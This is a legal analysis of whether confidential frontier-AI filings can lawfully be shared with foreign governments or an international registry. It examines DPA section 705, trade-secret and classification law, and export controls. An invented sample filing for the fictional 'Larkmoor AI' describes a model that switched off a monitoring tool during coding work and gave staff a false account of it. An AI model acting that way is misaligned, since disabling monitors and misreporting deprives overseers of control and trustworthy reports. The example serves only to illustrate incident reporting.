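# Legal barriers to sharing confidential frontier AI filings with foreign governments and international bodies

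## The filings, the registry and three kinds of confidentiality rule

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a legal threshold. Lawmakers usually set the threshold in computing operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California and New York use 10^26, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Frontier developers give governments much that the public never sees, including incident reports, risk summaries and early access to unreleased models. A filing is any such notice, report or summary, whether a law requires it or the company volunteers it.

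In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body could keep a registry of large training runs, using information supplied by national governments. Much of that information is in confidential filings, so the registry would depend on whether the law lets an official who received a document in confidence give it to another country or an international body.

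### What developers give governments now

| Jurisdiction | Filing | Recipient | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety framework and model reports under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Signing the code is voluntary; the legal duties behind it are not |
| EU | Serious incident reports | AI Office | Yes |
| California | Critical safety incident reports, within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
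| California | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal model use, every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, for large developers |
| New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident reports, within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| New York (from January 2027) | Statement of ownership, offices and contacts, every two years | Department of Financial Services | Yes, for large developers |
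| US federal | Early versions of models, for testing | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No |
| US federal | Access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days | Agencies acting under Executive Order 14409 | No |
| UK | Access to unreleased safeguards, for testing | AI Security Institute | No |

"Large" in the state rows means annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A company can show that it meets the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice, and signatories must then give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

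Every federal arrangement in the table is now voluntary. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training above a compute threshold, and those reports were the American filings most like registry entries. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026). The testing agreements also date from the Biden years, but officials have since renegotiated them, CGTN (2026) reported. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

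Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opened a second voluntary channel in June 2026. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The order rules out interpreting this as a licensing requirement. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalized the detailed framework in August but had not released it as of September 10.

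The companies' later joint commitment at the White House, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, probably adds little that a registry could use. It provides for outside audits and internal progress reports to a committee of each company's board.

Even the mandatory filings give companies wide discretion over what they disclose. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU code requires a description of how a company has used its model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what information about internal deployment a company must include. Two filings under the same heading may therefore be hard to compare.

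### What a registry would record, and why national filings would feed it

*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes that each national government keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would report a model's architecture, size, training compute and training data before deploying it publicly. The registry would list only finished models, so a government would not learn from it about models still in training or models that a company never releases to the public.

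International proposals tend to require earlier reporting. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each state to report any training run above a "Monitored Threshold" to an international technical body before the run begins. The body could order a pause if monitoring found worrying capabilities. The treaty would ban training runs above a higher threshold.

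Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes a more gradual path, with national regulation first and an International AI Agency that harmonizes and monitors it afterwards. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. Belfield sorts what companies should tell their own government into four groups: notice of a frontier training run, the physical and digital security around it, large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. (The paper describes these as existing American requirements. That was true in 2024.)

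One reason for the agency to go through national governments, rather than ask the companies directly, is that treaties bind states. An international body has no power over a company in California unless the United States grants it some, whereas a national regulator can fine the company. Belfield emphasizes building on the national regimes already in place, which need to cover only five to ten companies because so few can afford a frontier run. The aim is for governments to be confident that nobody is conducting a secret or unsafe run, and a state can be confident about its rivals only if their filings reach some common place.

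Filings are the companies' own accounts of themselves, and no regulator has an independent technical means of checking that reported compute is accurate or that every run has been declared, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise says that self-reporting in the EU, the US and China does not replace outside verification. A registry would repeat any errors in the filings, but it could still catch some things that a single government cannot. For example, if a developer splits one run between two countries so that each half falls below the local threshold, only someone holding both filings can add them up.

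Proposals also differ on which training runs to record. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four specify compute thresholds. The thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 operations. A lower threshold would put more companies' secrets at stake.

### Exemption, prohibition, gateway

Three kinds of rule govern what an official may do with a filing, and they are easy to confuse because all three are called confidentiality rules.

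An exemption lets an agency refuse a public records request. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right of access to government records, subject to nine exemptions. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Freedom of Information Act* page lists confidential business information among them, and its wording is permissive: the Act "allows the government to protect certain information". An agency may be able to refuse a request for a developer's incident report on that ground, but the exemption by itself does not oblige the agency to keep the report from anyone.

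A prohibition forbids an official to disclose information, often under criminal penalty. The federal Trade Secrets Act, the general American example, makes it a crime for an official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Other prohibitions depend on how the government obtained the information, as with the secrecy clause of the Defense Production Act, or on who holds it, as with the duty of professional secrecy that binds EU officials. A promise to the company may have a similar effect. Access under Executive Order 14409 is subject to nondisclosure requirements, but the framework is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agency could show anything to an ally under those requirements.

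A gateway permits disclosure to named recipients under stated conditions. Under California's gateway for incident reports, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include foreign governments. According to Gluck's summary, New York's gateway permits disclosure of incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities". Whether that phrase could include foreign governments depends on the statute's text.

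Under these definitions, an exemption from public records law does not determine whether an agency may share a filing with a foreign government. Suppose a journalist and the British AI Security Institute both want the same incident report from a US agency. The exemption lets the agency refuse the journalist's request, but it doesn't govern sharing with the institute, because an official who sends the institute a copy is not answering a public records request. That official needs to know whether a prohibition covers the report and, if so, whether a gateway names a recipient like the institute. If there is no gateway, the company's consent may be enough. This consent is called a waiver, and it usually names the authority that may see the information.

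A government can withhold a document from the public and still share it with others, as a recent dispute shows. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text of the federal testing framework and then went to court for it. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, partly because the government had reportedly disclosed it to private companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the memorandum is right, companies had read a document that the public could not get. The refusal left open whether, say, the Canadian government could have a copy. The framework is the government's own document and not a developer's filing,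 but the same reasoning applies to a filing.

The exemptions that matter to a transfer are those in the recipient country's public records law. Once a filing arrives, people there can request it under that law, so the sending government will want to know that the recipient can refuse.

### Publication, a foreign regulator, an international body

Publication irreversibly makes a filing available to everyone, including competitors and hostile states. Companies have most reason to fear publication, and we can infer little from the rules against it about whether narrower disclosures are allowed. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. Taken literally, such a direction would not stop CAISI from sending the same findings to a foreign counterpart in confidence.

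Disclosure to a foreign regulator gives the filing to one identifiable authority with its own secrecy laws and courts. For the US government, the EU's AI Office counts as a foreign regulator because it enforces a law against companies, even though it serves 27 states. The sender can negotiate terms with such an authority and stop sending filings if the authority breaks them. The risk is onward transfer, where the recipient passes the information to someone else, perhaps a ministry that also promotes a domestic AI company.

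An international body is harder to fit into existing law. A gateway that names "foreign authorities" may not cover an organization that is not an authority of any state. The body's staff come from many countries, and a national law that punishes leaks by national officials may not apply to them. Their confidentiality duties have to come from the treaty that creates the body, or from laws that member states pass to support it.

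The body's own rules on onward transfer also matter more, because its members may include the sender's rivals. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty bars the treaty's agency from sharing information about declared training runs unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs all the treaty parties. That rule is sensible for a treaty that needs enforcement, but a government that files under it agrees in advance that every other party may learn about the run if the agency finds a violation. A national gateway would have to authorize both the filing with the agency and the agency's disclosure to the other parties.

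### The sample filing

The following notice and the company in it are invented. The notice combines Belfield's four groups of information with the kind of incident that the state laws cover. In practice, these pieces would often arrive in separate filings.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkmoor AI, a US company with revenue above $500 million and customers in California, New York and the EU |
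| Start date | March 1, 2027 |
| Planned compute | 3×10^26 operations |
| Chips | 100,000, all at one data center in Ohio |
| Security measures | Model weights stay on an isolated network; two employees must approve any copy; an outside firm attacks the system twice a year |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The predecessor model completed 7 of 10 simulated network intrusions and gave partial help on biological-weapons tasks |
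| Safety incident | In January 2027 the predecessor, during routine coding work, switched off a monitoring tool and gave staff a false account of it; they noticed six hours later |

The test results and the incident concern the predecessor because the new model does not exist yet. The planned run is 30 times the EU compute threshold and three times the one in California and New York. *How to Catch a GPU* lists thresholds for four proposals, two of which would ban a run with this much total compute. The other two would only license or monitor the run based on its total compute, but they also cap processing speed. By the estimate below, Larkmoor's data center would exceed the stricter cap of 10^19 operations a second, so a third proposal would also ban the run.

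Some of these lines are more sensitive than others. Charnock and colleagues say that early knowledge of a new training run would help competitors, and they warn that details of safeguards could help an adversary evade them. They also suggest giving some information to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay, which implies that some of it needs to stay secret only for a limited time. The start date is very useful to a rival in February 2027 and probably of little use once the model is on sale, while a description of the isolated network may stay dangerous for years.

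A reader can also learn more from the lines together than from each one separately. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that, the data center performs 4×10^19 operations a second. The run then takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, and ends in late May. A competitor could work that out from three lines of the filing and start planning around Larkmoor's next release, even though none of them mentions a release.

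An official deciding what to send abroad may therefore have to assess each part of the filing separately, as well as the filing as a whole. Larkmoor's status as a large frontier developer will be public anyway, because New York must publish a list of the companies that file ownership statements. Both states' gateways cover this kind of incident report. Neither gateway clearly covers the start date or the chip count, which are the details a registry of training runs would most need.

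## The secrecy clause of the US Defense Production Act

The federal government could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to make Larkmoor report its start date and chip count before training begins. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry toward defense needs. The Biden administration based its AI reporting requirement on section 705. But the section also has a secrecy clause, backed by criminal penalties, that covers whatever the government collects under it. That clause probably stops officials from passing the information to another country.

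### What the government can demand

Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act, which is a loose test. In 2003 Congress made clear that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, the kind of study the AI requirement relied on.

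Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register (2015) that it may ask a company for information identical to what another agency holds if it cannot get that agency's copy. So if California offered Commerce its copy of Larkmoor's incident report, Larkmoor could object to filing the report again. It would be harder for Larkmoor to object to questions about the start date and chip count, because no other American law requires it to report them.

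If a company refuses to answer, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

### How the information becomes secret

Section 705(d) makes information confidential if the President deems it confidential or if the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. The clause is broader than trade secret law in that nobody has to show that the information is valuable or even secret. Larkmoor could request confidentiality for its whole filing, including the location of a data center that local newspapers have probably written about.

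Officials may not let confidential information be "published or disclosed" unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer.

In practice, confidentiality is automatic. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, uses section 705 to send mandatory surveys to whole industries. Its regulations deem every survey answer confidential (15 CFR § 702.3). Companies may also request confidentiality, though the bureau said in the Federal Register that this would probably be redundant. The regulations define "confidential" by reference to section 705(d), which keeps the term separate from the classification of national security secrets.

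The statute has no exception for a company's consent, so a waiver alone does not lift the secrecy requirement. Suppose Larkmoor signs a waiver allowing Commerce to show its filing to the British AI Security Institute. The waiver would withdraw Larkmoor's request for confidentiality, but the bureau's regulation would still deem the filing confidential. Commerce could fix this without Congress, since the statute lets the government decide what to deem confidential. It could amend section 702.3 to exempt disclosures to a recipient the company has approved.

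Larkmoor could also send the institute its own copy, if export controls allow it. The clause restricts information "obtained under this section", meaning information the government has collected, so it does not restrict what a company does with its own records.

### Does "disclosed" cover a foreign government?

Section 705 doesn't define "disclosed". The ordinary reading is that "published" covers release to the public and "disclosed" covers something more, or Congress would not have needed the second word. It most naturally covers giving the information to a particular outsider, such as a foreign regulator. The clause does not exempt any class of recipient. The Act's provision on reviewing foreign investment expressly allows sharing with allies, so Congress knew how to write such a permission and did not include one in section 705.

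The most useful evidence comes from a paragraph that Congress repealed in 1992. Congress had added it in June 1953, after wartime price controls ended, as a special rule for the files of the Office of Price Stabilization, which had run the controls. The wording, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, barred anyone from disclosing the files "either to the public or to another Federal agency". Congress and the Justice Department were exceptions, and the President could release the files more widely by making the usual national-defense finding. The office had been gone for decades by 1992, so the repeal probably just removed an obsolete rule and tells us little about the rest of the clause.

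The 1953 wording treats a transfer between two agencies of the same government as a disclosure, so a transfer to another country is surely one too. Another possible reading is that Congress had to mention other agencies specifically because the ordinary clause leaves them free to share among themselves. Commerce's practice fits this reading fairly well, since it conducts its industry studies at the request of other agencies and chooses the companies to survey together with them. But this reading would allow sharing only among American agencies. Section 705 gives the information to the President, so the executive branch can be thought of as a single holder, but the British government is not part of it on any theory.

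On balance, "disclosed" very likely covers sharing with a foreign government, and an international body is no less of an outsider. A government lawyer who wanted to make the transfer could argue that a confidential exchange between governments isn't a disclosure, because the information stays away from the public and from competitors. The 1953 paragraph weakens this argument because it restricted exactly that kind of exchange. A better argument is that courts read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is unclear. This might protect an official from prosecution, but it would not show that the transfer was authorized.

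### The national-defense exception

The exception is therefore the only route in the statute, but a single Commerce official can use it to release survey answers. The President need not make the finding personally. According to the Federal Register, a 2012 executive order delegated the decision to several agencies, and the Secretary of Commerce passed it on to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security.

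The Under Secretary must make a more demanding finding, that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defense. It isn't enough that disclosure would be harmless, or even helpful to diplomacy. But the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure, and military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation.

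Some lines of the sample filing meet this test more easily than others. If the Under Secretary thought the earlier model's success at simulated network intrusions pointed to a threat to allies' power grids, it would be reasonable to find that Britain should see the test results. Sending the start date and chip count to a registry would be harder to justify. The Under Secretary would have to accept that the United States is safer if other countries report their runs, and that they will do so only if the United States reports its own. The argument is respectable, and arms control agreements depend on a similar one, but an official could easily reject it.

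The wording doesn't clearly prevent a standing finding for a whole category of information, so a registry might not need a new decision for each filing. A later Under Secretary could withdraw the finding, though. The exception also sets no terms for the recipient, such as a written agreement, equivalent secrecy laws or limits on onward transfer, so American officials would have to negotiate these themselves.

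Sharing only totals might not avoid the clause, because there are so few frontier developers that a total could reveal one company's filing. The Bureau of Industry and Security releases data from its space industry survey only in aggregated form to protect what individual companies submitted, which works when a survey covers hundreds of suppliers. Larkmoor, however, might have the only large run in a given quarter, and the total compute for that quarter would then be Larkmoor's. A count of runs above a threshold would reveal less, but it would also be much less useful to a registry.

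### The AI reporting requirement of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, instructed Commerce to use the Act to obtain regular reports from AI developers. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report on:

- current and planned training runs, and the security around them
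- who held the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run a copy
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order set the reporting threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which Larkmoor's 100,000 chips would just reach.

Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024, then proposed a permanent rule that September. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training such a model or acquiring such a cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Under this rule, Commerce would have learned of Larkmoor's March 2027 run in the autumn of 2026. No federal, state or EU filing requirement in force today would give an American agency that much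 notice.

The proposal would have put the new duty in Part 702, beside the industry surveys and their confidentiality provision. Section 702.3 automatically protects information "submitted in response to a survey", but a mandatory quarterly notice may not count as such a response. Answers to the bureau's follow-up questions would more likely have qualified. This difference probably would not have mattered much, because a company could have secured confidentiality for its notice by requesting it. Commerce recognized that the material was sensitive and invited comments on how to collect and store it. Sending a report abroad would still have required the Under Secretary's finding.

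President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, and no AI reporting duty exists under the Act today. The revocation left section 705 unchanged, so a President could restore the requirement without a new law. Commerce could also send AI developers a one-time mandatory survey under the existing regulations if another agency asked for a study and the White House budget office approved the questions. The answers would automatically be confidential.

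### When the Act expires

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. The sunset clause, titled *Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code, exempts a few sections, including the one on foreign investment. It does not exempt Section 705, so the power to demand information and the secrecy clause expire on the same date.

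Congress let the Act expire on September 30, 2025. The lapse lasted into November and probably ended when President Trump signed a stopgap law on November 12. That law extended various authorizations, according to the research service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). By 2026, the Act's expiry date was September 30, 2026.

The next stopgap law, signed on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*), extended the Act again. Section 2004 of that law replaces September 30 with December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Act was therefore still in force in October, when the administration was using it to try to raise fuel production, according to *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (CBS News, 2026). Section 705 expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

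Lapses are uncommon, but they have happened before. The research service lists one other in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, and says there were at least two in all. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code suggest another gap in 1992, when the Act was due to expire on March 1 and Congress did not pass the extension until late October.

### What a lapse does to information already collected

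Commerce may still hold answers to the 2024 pilot survey. If so, it has already held them through one lapse and may soon hold them through another. Two parts of the Act conflict, so it is unclear whether the answers remain secret during a lapse.

The secrecy clause appears to expire with the rest of that part of the Act, because the sunset clause exempts only the sections it names and the secrecy clause is not in one of them. But section 705 grants the power to collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Those words would have no effect if section 705 always expired on the same day as the rest of the Act. If Congress meant the power to collect information to outlive the Act by two years, it presumably meant the secrecy clause to last as long. Otherwise, officials could demand information that they had no duty under the Act to protect.

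It is hard to predict which text a court would follow. Congress rewrote the main sunset provision in 2009, and the provision's specific list of sections that remain in force is strong evidence of which ones do. But courts dislike readings that make part of a statute pointless. Because a few sections never expire, one could also argue that the Act never wholly goes out of effect and that the two years therefore never start.

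Under section 706(b), the end of any authority under the Act does not block a prosecution for an offense committed before the termination date. If the Act expires on December 11, prosecutors could still charge an official who leaked Larkmoor's filing on December 9. To charge an official who leaked it on December 14, they would have to persuade a court that the secrecy clause was still in force that day, and the narrow reading of criminal statutes would favor the official.

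The sunset clause preserves any "commitment or other obligation" that the government entered into before the Act ended. A company could argue that this includes a promise of confidentiality. But the surrounding text is about loans, guarantees and payments, so a court might well limit the phrase to financial commitments.

Congress can repair most of the damage after a lapse by backdating the Act's renewal. When it renewed the Act in August 1991, it made the extension effective from October 20, 1990, the day the old one had run out. With a backdated renewal, the secrecy clause would again protect anything that officials had kept to themselves in the meantime. But the renewal couldn't criminalize a disclosure that was legal when it happened, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and it couldn't retrieve a document that had already gone abroad.

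If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the Trade Secrets Act, which does not expire, would still protect some of the filed material. Protection would end only for material that section 705(d) covers solely because the company requested confidentiality or the bureau deemed it confidential. The Defense Production Act's current extension lasts ten weeks, but some of Larkmoor's filing needs protection for years. A registry that promised companies long-term secrecy would need a more durable legal basis than section 705.

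### What the pending bill would change

H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would move the expiry date to September 30, 2031. It would also renumber section 705 as section 305 and raise the maximum fine for an unlawful disclosure from $10,000 to $100,000. It would keep the words "published or disclosed" and the national-defense exception, so sending a filing to a foreign government would be as hard as it is now.

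The bill would make larger changes to the power to collect information. It would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", so information would have to be necessary to administer or enforce the Act. Information for industry studies would have to be "essential" to them. A developer fighting a revived AI reporting rule would have better arguments than under the present wording. The bill would also send every civil challenge to action under the Act, presumably including a company's attempt to stop a transfer abroad, straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

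The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its provisions might also pass as part of the annual defense bill. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that repeats some of the bill's language and appears to be meant for the defense bill.

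## Voluntary, classified and export-controlled information held by the US government

No AI reporting duty is in force under the Defense Production Act, so most of what the US government learns about unreleased models comes from companies that chose to share it. The company's agreement is sometimes enough to allow the government to send this information abroad. But officials usually obtain the information by promising to keep it confidential. They may then classify it, which makes the company's agreement irrelevant, and export controls may apply to the technical parts.

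### What Executive Order 14409 promises developers

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, makes government access to a covered frontier model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It does not define these requirements or specify who may see the testers' findings. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the details were still to be negotiated and advised developers to study them before opting in. The requirement on "use" may matter as much as the one on nondisclosure. If the terms allow the government to use its access only to assess cyber risk, an official who entered the results in a registry would violate those terms even if the registry kept everything secret.

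These requirements apply only to model access. The order also lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model, and that conversation could reveal more of the information a registry would collect. Larkmoor could hardly ask about its planned model without mentioning the compute and the timing. The order sets no confidentiality terms for the conversation, though the framework that implements it may.

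The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an official broke the promise, Larkmoor could sue only under a signed agreement or a statute. The promise is therefore a weaker barrier than section 705, which carries criminal penalties. It is also easier to remove, because Larkmoor and the government could agree in writing that the British AI Security Institute may see the test results.

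It is unknown whether the framework allows this. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at an August White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On September 9, a coalition asked the President to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments.

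Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If so, the framework would give a registry no information about open models, which anyone can download and run. It would also select models by capability, whereas a registry of large training runs would select them by compute.

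A foreign agency might also get early access to a model as a "trusted partner". Under the order, the government and the developer choose these partners together, and the order does not require them to be American. A foreign testing institute might qualify if its work helped to secure critical infrastructure. It would then get the model from the developer, but would learn only what the developer chose to share about the training run.

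Coverage of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, mentions no terms on sharing information. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text and mentions no duty to send the government anything and no term on foreign governments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the deal as "police yourselves". The outside audits would be relevant to a registry, but the government gets no copy to pass on.

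### Testing agreements and the law on cooperative research

CAISI's first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

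NIST called these agreements memoranda of understanding, but a federal statute on cooperative research may govern them whatever their title. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment or services to a joint project with a company, which contributes resources of its own. Model testing fits that description reasonably well. If the statute applies, it has two confidentiality rules:

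- The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. This is a prohibition with no time limit, and it has no gateway for foreign governments.
- For information that the joint research itself produces, the laboratory may provide protection for up to five years if the information would have been confidential coming from the company. Protection here is a choice.

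So the rule for a test result could depend on who ran the test. Suppose Larkmoor's staff found that the predecessor model completed 7 of 10 simulated intrusions, and the company gave CAISI the score. CAISI may not disclose the score because it obtained it from the company. If CAISI's staff ran the same test under the agreement, the score would come from the joint research, and CAISI could decide to show it to the British institute. The agreement's nondisclosure terms or the general law on trade secrets might still forbid that.

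The chip count and start date could only come from Larkmoor, so the stricter rule would cover them if they are confidential. The statute doesn't mention waivers, but a written waiver naming the recipient would probably be enough because the prohibition exists to protect the company. Such a waiver would not be enough under section 705.

### How a developer's information becomes classified

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, uses the classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, because the criteria are secret.

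Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets the general rules on classification. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it falls into a listed category and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. One category is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and another includes the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. A document that repeats classified information is classified as well. Larkmoor's score on the benchmark could therefore be classified even if nothing about the model is, because the score may reveal what the NSA tests for and where it set the threshold.

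Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal separately. This could apply to the sample filing, whose lines together reveal when training will end. A government file may also contain more than the filing. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face detailed questions about architecture, training data and attempts to break their models' safeguards. It warns that concentrating such details in federal systems could attract attackers, which would give officials another reason to classify the information.

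In May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to deploy their systems on the Defense Department's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Records of how a model performs there, including any misbehavior, will probably be classified. A registry that requested incident reports might therefore get them for a model's commercial use but not for its military use.

Classification normally doesn't cover a company's own records unless the company made them under a classified contract. Larkmoor could still show the British institute its own test logs, subject to export controls. But it could not authorize CAISI or the NSA to share their classified assessment, because a company can waive only the protection that exists for its own benefit.

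### Who may release classified information to a foreign state

Under 50 U.S.C. § 783, a federal employee who gives classified information to a representative of a foreign government commits a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, unless the President or the head of the employee's agency specifically authorized the disclosure. The agency head's authorization may not be enough, because classified information stays under the control of the agency that classified it. For example, the Commerce Department could not normally release an NSA assessment without the NSA's consent or the President's direction.

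For classified military information, officials also follow the National Disclosure Policy, which dates from 1971 and applies across agencies. A release must be consistent with American foreign policy and security aims, bring the United States a benefit at least equal to the value of the information, and be limited to what its purpose requires. The recipient must protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States does. Intelligence agencies have their own release rules, and either those rules or the National Disclosure Policy might apply to the NSA's work on commercial models.

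A recipient normally shows that it will provide this protection through a general security agreement. The US government cannot discipline foreign civil servants and can rarely prosecute them, so it needs the other government to make a binding promise to apply its own secrecy laws. These agreements typically forbid the recipient to pass the information to a third party or use it for another purpose without the sender's consent. The United States has had one with Britain since 1961 and one with the European Union since 2007. The agreements set the terms for handling information that a government chooses to send, but don't require it to send any.

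A new registry body would start without such an agreement. It could negotiate one, as NATO's members have done for information they exchange within the alliance. But a registry is meant to let its members see one another's entries, and under the ban on onward transfer the United States would have to consent to every member as a recipient, including China if it joined. I expect any American administration would refuse consent for anything with an NSA classification.

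The practical solution is to send an unclassified version. Intelligence agencies often write a short summary, with sources and methods removed, for readers who cannot see the full report. A summary of the Larkmoor assessment might give the date of the run and omit the benchmark results. Even saying that the model is "covered" might reveal too much, since anyone who knew its results on public tests could start to estimate the secret threshold.

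### When a transfer counts as an export

Export controls apply to the content of a transfer whether or not it is secret, and to companies as well as officials. *§ 734.13 Export*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, counts any transmission of a controlled item out of the United States as an export. It also counts the release of technology to a foreign person inside the country, known as a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released through a conversation, a written exchange or an inspection that reveals it. If an annex to Larkmoor's filing contained controlled technology, emailing it to London would be an export, and so would letting a British official read it in Washington. The regulations define "foreign person" to include foreign governments and international organizations, so the same rules apply when the recipient is a public authority.

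However, few lines of the sample filing would qualify as technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, while the regulations use the word "required". A start date or a chip count is not enough to build a model. A score of 7 out of 10 on simulated intrusions is not technology either, but the working attack code behind it might be, and so might laboratory instructions from the biological-weapons tests. This barrier would rarely affect a registry that took only headline facts, but it would often affect a body that inspected models or training methods.

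An export doesn't always require a license. That depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and much ordinary technology can go to Britain without one. Where a license is necessary, a license exception may stand in for it. The most relevant is BIS's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which covers:

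- US government agencies and personnel
- agencies of cooperating governments
- international nuclear safeguards
- inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention
- the International Space Station

The eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* shows that the exception was still in force in June 2026. A testing institute in an allied country might qualify as an agency of a cooperating government if the item is eligible. An AI registry would not fit any category, because those for international inspectors cover nuclear and chemical inspections. Commerce could amend the regulation to add an AI body, using the nuclear and chemical entries as templates.

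### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

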